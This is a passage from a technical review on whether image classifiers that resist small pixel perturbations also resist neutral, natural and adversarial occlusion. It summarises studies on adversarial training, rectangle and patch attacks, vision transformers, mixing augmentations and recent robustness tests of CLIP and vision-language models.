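If small perturbations and occlusion measured the same property, a classifier that withstood one should usually withstand the other, and training that helped against one should also help against the other. Whether this happens depends on what covers the image. Neutral occlusion covers part of the image with a plain fill, such as grey or black. Natural occlusion uses something a camera might record, such as leaves, smoke or rain. Adversarial occlusion uses a patch chosen to do the most harm.

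### Adversarially trained networks under attack in a small area

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, trained networks to resist whole-image perturbations and then attacked only a small part of each picture. One task was to recognise ten people from photographs of their faces. The undefended network got 98.9% of the clean photographs right, but only 1.7% under 20 steps of PGD with an epsilon of 4/255. The researchers defended it with curriculum adversarial training, which starts with a small epsilon and doubles it in stages. A network trained up to an epsilon of 8/255 got 88.9% right under the same attack.

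The attacker could then put any pattern inside a pair of eyeglass frames that covered 6.5% of the pixels. Against strong versions of this attack, every adversarially trained network fell below 40% accuracy. The most resistant network, produced by ordinary adversarial training at 8/255, recognised fewer than 70% of the clean faces. The curriculum networks, including the one that had kept 88.9%, did better on clean faces but worse against the frames.

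The frames may be a stronger attack than a perturbation of 4/255, but a rough check with the earlier linear model suggests that this doesn't explain the failure. An attacker who pushes pixels all the way to black or white changes them by about half the brightness range on average. In a linear score with equal weights, doing this to 6.5% of the pixels has the same effect as changing every pixel by about 8/255. Under a whole-image attack of that size, the curriculum networks trained up to 8/255 and 16/255 still had 69% and 74% accuracy. However, a face recogniser may be unusually sensitive around the eyes.

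Small traffic-sign images gave a similar result. Wu's team attacked 40 stop signs with patterned stickers, and no adversarially trained network stayed above 50% accuracy under the stronger attacks. They considered whether resistance to whole-image perturbations is too hard to learn, or whether it can be learned but doesn't protect against stickers and frames. The same networks did well against whole-image attacks, which favours the second explanation.

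Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common prediction, also transferred poorly on faces. With enough noise, it kept 83% accuracy against a whole-image attack with an L2 norm of 3, but less than 20% against even fairly weak frame attacks. It did better on stop signs, where it kept 62.5% accuracy against the strongest stickers.

### Training on adversarial rectangles

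To train networks against adversarial occlusion, Wu and colleagues designed a rectangle attack that combines the two tests:

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle over the picture and keep the position where it raises the loss most. This is an ordinary occlusion test, with the position chosen to do harm.
2. Run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle, with an epsilon large enough to allow almost any pattern.

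Trying every position is slow, so a faster version tries only the positions where the squared gradients have the largest sums. The rectangles covered about 10% of a face image or 5% of a sign. Wu's team then trained networks on the attacked images with their correct labels.

The table compares three traffic-sign networks. The sticker column gives accuracy on the 40 stop signs after 1,000 attack steps, while the other two columns cover all sign types under 20 steps of PGD.

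| Training | Stickers | Whole image, 4/255 | Whole image, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 61.6% | 24.7% |
| Curriculum adversarial training, up to 16/255 | 42.5% | 92.5% | 86.8% |
| Adversarial rectangles, 7 by 7 pixels | 88.5% | 77.1% | 42.8% |

Each kind of training works best against its own attack but also helps somewhat against the other. Another version of rectangle training reached 90.5% against the stickers.

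On faces, rectangle training gave no useful protection against whole-image attacks. At an attack strength of 4/255, four rectangle-trained networks had accuracies between 0.4% and 3.4%, and the undefended network had 1.7%. At 2/255, their accuracies were between 33% and 41%, below the undefended network's 44%. Wu's team expected little transfer because rectangle training prepares a network for changes to a small part of the image, while a whole-image attack changes every pixel.

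The face networks were also tested with a patch designed in advance to work on many photographs and placed at random. This is a weaker form of adversarial occlusion because the attacker doesn't adapt the patch to each image.

| Area covered | Ordinary training | Curriculum, up to 16/255 | Adversarial rectangles, 100 by 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.7% | 48.3% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 97.8% |
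| 15% | 19.4% | 28.9% | 97.2% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 23.5% | 81.2% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 19.0% | 24.2% |

The effect of adversarial training on robustness to patches depends on the task and the patch size. All eight adversarially trained face networks were less accurate than the undefended one against the smallest patch. They were more accurate against the largest, but none reached 20%. On traffic signs, the curriculum network trained on perturbations of up to 16/255 was more accurate than the undefended one at every patch size.

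Training with rectangles also worked against patches shaped like triangles and hearts, and it improved resistance to an attack that makes large changes to a few separate pixels. It seems to help against large changes to a small part of the image, whatever their shape.

A network can have one kind of robustness without the other. Suppose, for example, that a classifier divides the picture into 100 regions, computes a number for each and predicts "boat" if their sum is positive. In one photograph every region gives 0.3, so the sum is 30.

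- **With a cap.** The classifier limits each region's number to between −1 and 1. A patch over ten regions can lower the total only to 17, so the label stays the same. But if a faint perturbation can lower every number by 0.31, the total falls to −1 and the label flips.
- **Without a cap.** A faint perturbation can lower each number by at most 0.1, so the total stays at 20 or above. But a patch that drives a single region to −40 lowers the total to −10.3 and flips the label.

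Both versions pass the neutral test, because if a grey fill makes a region count as zero, covering half the picture leaves a total of 15 in both. Rectangle training may teach a network something like the cap, and whole-image adversarial training may teach it something like the limit on faint changes, but Wu's experiments don't test this directly.

### Larger rectangles and coarser changes

In *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), Naseer, Khan and colleagues ran the rectangle attack on CIFAR-10 networks that had been trained with several kinds of adversarial training. TRADES lets the developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. Feature scattering perturbs images without using their labels. The team's own method pushes each image towards the style, content and label of a picture from another class.

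The table gives accuracy under 20 steps of whole-image PGD at 8/255 and under rectangles placed by trying every position. The rectangles cover from 2.4% to 11.8% of the image.

| Training | Whole image | 5 by 5 | 7 by 7 | 9 by 9 | 11 by 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 38.5% | 21.0% | 8.6% | 2.4% |
| PGD adversarial training | 44.9% | 33.8% | 23.7% | 7.9% | 3.0% |
| TRADES | 56.6% | 39.2% | 28.0% | 8.8% | 3.2% |
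| Feature scattering | 70.5% | 49.1% | 42.2% | 22.3% | 12.5% |
| Stylised training | 80.7% | 56.4% | 51.0% | 31.1% | 23.1% |

Standard adversarial training and TRADES raise whole-image accuracy from zero to about 50% but hardly change the result for the two largest rectangles. They help a little at 7 by 7, by 3 and 7 points. (The ordinary and PGD-trained networks have slightly different clean accuracies in the two tests, so they may not be exactly the same copies.)

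When the faster, gradient-based search chose the position, both methods did worse than ordinary training at every size. At 7 by 7, their accuracy was 29.7% and 30.5%, compared with 42.3% for the ordinary network. Part of this gap comes from their lower clean accuracy, but the ordinary network also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy, 44% compared with 34% and 36%.

Comparing the two searches also shows how well gradients predict which positions are most harmful to cover. For the ordinary network at 7 by 7, trying every position lowered accuracy by 21 points more than the gradient search did. The difference was only 6 points for PGD adversarial training and 2.5 for TRADES, so large gradients predicted harmful positions better in those two networks, which fits Shah's DiffROAR results. But the difference was about 14 points for feature scattering and stylised training, so not every method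 that improves accuracy under PGD makes gradients predict them this well.

Feature scattering and stylised training improve both results, which suggests that one training method can bring both kinds of robustness. But their scores may be too high. Stylised training scores 80.7% under PGD, while the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench reaches 75.28% under the stronger AutoAttack. If the gradients of these networks are misleading for PGD, the rectangle attack would also be weaker, because it uses PGD inside the rectangle.

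*Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (Shao, Perera and colleagues, 2022) reports a result that seems to contradict these findings. On CIFAR-10 images from six of the ten classes, adversarial training raised accuracy under the rectangle attack from 33% to 87%. But the paper doesn't specify whether this network was trained on the rectangle attack. In their whole-image tests, the researchers used the same attack settings for training and testing. If they did the same here, the result shows only that training on the rectangle attack improves accuracy under that attack.

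Adversarial training can even reduce robustness to coarse changes that don't hide any part of the image. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) altered images by making changes in the inner layers of an image generator. Changes to early layers affect coarse features such as an object's shape, while changes to late layers affect fine texture. The researchers measured how large a change had to be before each classifier predicted a chosen wrong class, and five people checked whether the image still showed the original class.

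| Classifier | Coarse changes | Fine changes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary training | 89 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet, ordinary training | 97 | 24 |
| ResNet50, adversarial training (L2) | 33 | 141 |
| ResNet50, adversarial training (L-infinity) | 29 | 102 |

The adversarially trained networks withstood much larger fine changes than standard networks did, but only about a third as much coarse change. Dunn and colleagues suggest that these networks have to depend more on coarse features because adversarial training makes fine ones unreliable. Such a network might also be more sensitive to a patch that hides or distorts a large shape, but Dunn and colleagues didn't test occlusion.

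*Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) tested the kinds of manipulations people use to get forbidden pictures past content filters. Adversarial training did not help against these either, but larger models and more pretraining data did.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers are the clearest evidence that a model can do very well under neutral occlusion and badly under adversarial occlusion. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) divided each ImageNet photograph into 196 patches and blacked out a random share of them. With half the patches black, a ResNet50 classified 0.1% of the photographs correctly, while DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, got 70% right. A larger transformer classified 37% correctly with 90% of the patches black. Transformers also did better when the black patches covered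 mainly the object or mainly the background.

The ResNet's 0.1% probably reflects missingness bias as well as lost information. The training methods also differed, which mattered in Blücher's comparison of two ResNet50s.

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, removed this difference by training ResNets with exactly the same settings as transformers of similar size. They damaged randomly chosen patches with 15 kinds of strong natural corruption, which resembles natural occlusion but is milder because some of the content may remain visible. In a separate test, they replaced between one and four patches with patterns computed to cause an error. The table covers only images that both networks in a pair classified correctly when clean, and shows the percentage of these that each network got wrong in each test.

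| Patches changed | ResNet50 | DeiT-small | ResNet18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted | 3.7 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 96 corrupted | 18.2 | 7.4 | 31.6 | 14.6 |
| All 196 corrupted | 49.8 | 38.9 | 61.3 | 55.9 |
| 1 adversarial | 30.6 | 61.5 | 39.4 | 63.3 |
| 2 adversarial | 59.3 | 95.4 | 73.8 | 95.8 |
| 4 adversarial | 87.2 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 |

The transformers do better on every row with corrupted patches but worse on every row with adversarial patches. DeiT-small makes far fewer errors when natural corruption covers nearly half of the image than when an adversarial pattern covers 0.5% of it.

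Gu and colleagues attribute both results to the transformer's attention weights. When a corrupted patch carries little useful information, the network can give it a low weight and rely on the rest. An attacker can exploit the same flexibility to make the network give one patch a very high weight, like the uncapped region in the simple model. As evidence, they report that the adversarial patch accounted for a larger share of the input gradient in transformers than in ResNets. Smoothing the attention weights, so that no single patch could dominate, made the transformers more robust to these attacks.

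The patch's position mattered much less for the transformers. For ResNet18, attacks worked best near the centre of the image, where the object usually is. For DeiT-tiny, they worked about equally well everywhere, so an attacker could use a corner that contributed little to the original prediction. Covering such a corner with grey would probably have no effect.

A transformer's weakness to patches also depends on details of the attack. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) points out that patches like Gu's must line up exactly with the network's grid, and that a one-pixel shift can make them much less effective. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches transferred from elsewhere reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 76% to 30% but succeeded less than 1% of the time against the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny. Adding noise to the pictures raised these success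 rates to about 6% and 11%. Transformers are therefore especially vulnerable to patches computed against them and aligned with their grid, but not to every adversarial patch.

Several early studies found transformers more robust than convolutional networks to whole-image perturbations. Naseer's team reported the same in 2021, but also found that training transformers to rely on shape made them more vulnerable to attack. Gu's team warn that apparent differences between architectures can come from different training methods. *Patch-Fool* (2022) found transformers more vulnerable than convolutional networks to an attack on a single patch. It also found that which architecture is more robust depends on how many pixels the attacker changes within a patch and by how much. Even two adversarial tests can therefore rank the same architectures differently.

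Some architectures do better under both natural and adversarial occlusion. *Robustness Out of the Box* (2020) tested networks designed to recognise partly hidden objects and found that they also resisted adversarial patches, without any adversarial training. The attacker had no access to the networks' gradients, so the result doesn't show that the networks would resist patches computed from those gradients.

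### Training on covered and mixed images

Many developers hide or replace parts of the training images to improve accuracy. Cutout covers a random square with a plain fill. CutMix pastes in a rectangle from another photograph and divides the label between the two classes by area, while Mixup blends two whole photographs. If the two tests measured the same property, this training against occlusion, which adds little computation, should also protect against small perturbations.

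Mixing training images with irregular masks can help against occlusion. *MixPro* (2023) used this method to improve DeiT-S at every level of patch removal. *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification* (2019) suggests that such gains can go unnoticed because standard test photographs contain few hidden objects.

Some results suggest that training on images with pasted regions also improves robustness to perturbations. *CutMix* (2019) tested the same ResNet-50 networks, trained with ordinary images, Mixup, Cutout or CutMix, under both FGSM and a hole in the centre of the image. *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods* (2020) also ran both tests on the same networks and found that CutMix improved accuracy on clean, attacked and occluded ImageNet photographs, although the network's average error over these and corrupted images was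 still 62%. *SaliencyMix* (2020), which chooses the pasted region by how much it stands out, did about 2 points better than CutMix under FGSM.

All three relied on FGSM, a weak attack. In *Stylized Adversarial Defense*, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 36.9% under FGSM but 0.0% under ten steps of PGD with the same epsilon. The FGSM gains from CutMix may therefore disappear under a stronger attack.

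*What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) used PGD to test networks that combined adversarial training with methods such as Mixup, CutMix and Cutout. With CutMix, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 41% at 8/255, and Cutout did poorly. Adversarial training without mixing reached about 45% in both Mądry's and Naseer's experiments, though with different networks. The 2022 paper concludes that simply adding these methods does not improve robustness. It argues that adversarially trained networks depend mainly on coarse patterns, which agrees with Dunn's findings, whereas Mixup and CutMix encourage a network to use fine detail.

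Some papers report improvements on both tests but ran them on different networks. *SUMix* (2024), for example, tested patch masking on ImageNet and FGSM on CIFAR-100. Its results show that a training method can help on both tests, but not that the same trained model is robust to both.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies use much larger models, but the main ones on occlusion do not run gradient attacks, and a recent study of gradient attacks does not test occlusion. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) covered pictures of 18 types of vehicle with neutral grey shapes that imitated rain, snow, bars or a sliding screen. They averaged accuracy as the covered area grew from 0% to 100%, then divided the result by accuracy on clean pictures.

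Two versions of CLIP, a transformer and a convolutional network, had the same clean accuracy of 34.8%. Averaged across the occlusions, the transformer kept 61.7% of that accuracy and the convolutional network kept 48.4%. The gap was largest for rain (54.7% against 32.6%) and smallest for the sliding screen (74.8% against 72.2%). Scattered coverings also reduced accuracy more than solid ones of the same total area. With about 80% of the picture covered, a stronger model lost 60 percentage points of accuracy under rain but 22 under bars.

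van Woerden and colleagues report that fine-tuning reduces robustness, but this partly reflects how they measure it. Training only a new final layer raised one model's clean accuracy from 55.6% to 88.0%, while its relative score under snow fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. Multiplying each score by the clean accuracy gives an average accuracy under snow of 30.0% before training and 31.7% after it. The new model lost a larger share of its accuracy but was no less accurate in the snow.

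In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) compared neutral and natural occlusion using the same masks for both. They hid up to 90% of each photograph of a car, filling the masks with grey, smoke, vegetation or rubble. For a network trained on uncovered cars, vegetation and rubble did more harm than grey. In maps of the network's attention, it stayed on the visible parts of the car under grey but often moved to the covering under vegetation or rubble, which may explain the difference. This resembles the effect of Gu's adversarial patches, although nobody had optimised these textures to mislead the network.

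To address this, Gijzen's team turns natural occlusion into neutral occlusion. Their method detects the covering as something unusual for a car, paints it grey, and chooses a network trained for about that amount of covering. Average accuracy across the levels of occlusion rose by 18.5 points over standard training on occluded images. Painting the covering grey reveals no more of the car, so it can help only by removing a distraction. A patch that doesn't look unusual might defeat this defence, but the team did not test adversarial patches.

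Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used PGD to attack two open models that answer questions about pictures in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*. On 500 questions, LLaVA-1.5-13B's score fell from 87.4% on clean images to 79.0% at a perturbation size of 8/255, while Llama 3.2 Vision's fell from 42.8% to 33.0%. Llama's clean score was far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, which Fox's team attribute mainly to their own set-up.

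These drops are smaller than those of ordinary classifiers, but they don't show that the models are robust. At an epsilon of 255/255, an attacker can replace the picture with any other, including a plain grey one, yet LLaVA still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. It may have got some of those answers from the wording of the question alone. Llama scored higher at 128/255 than at 8/255, although an attacker with the larger limit could use any perturbation allowed under the smaller one. Random variation between the samples of questions could explain part of this, but PGD probably also failed to find the most harmful changes.
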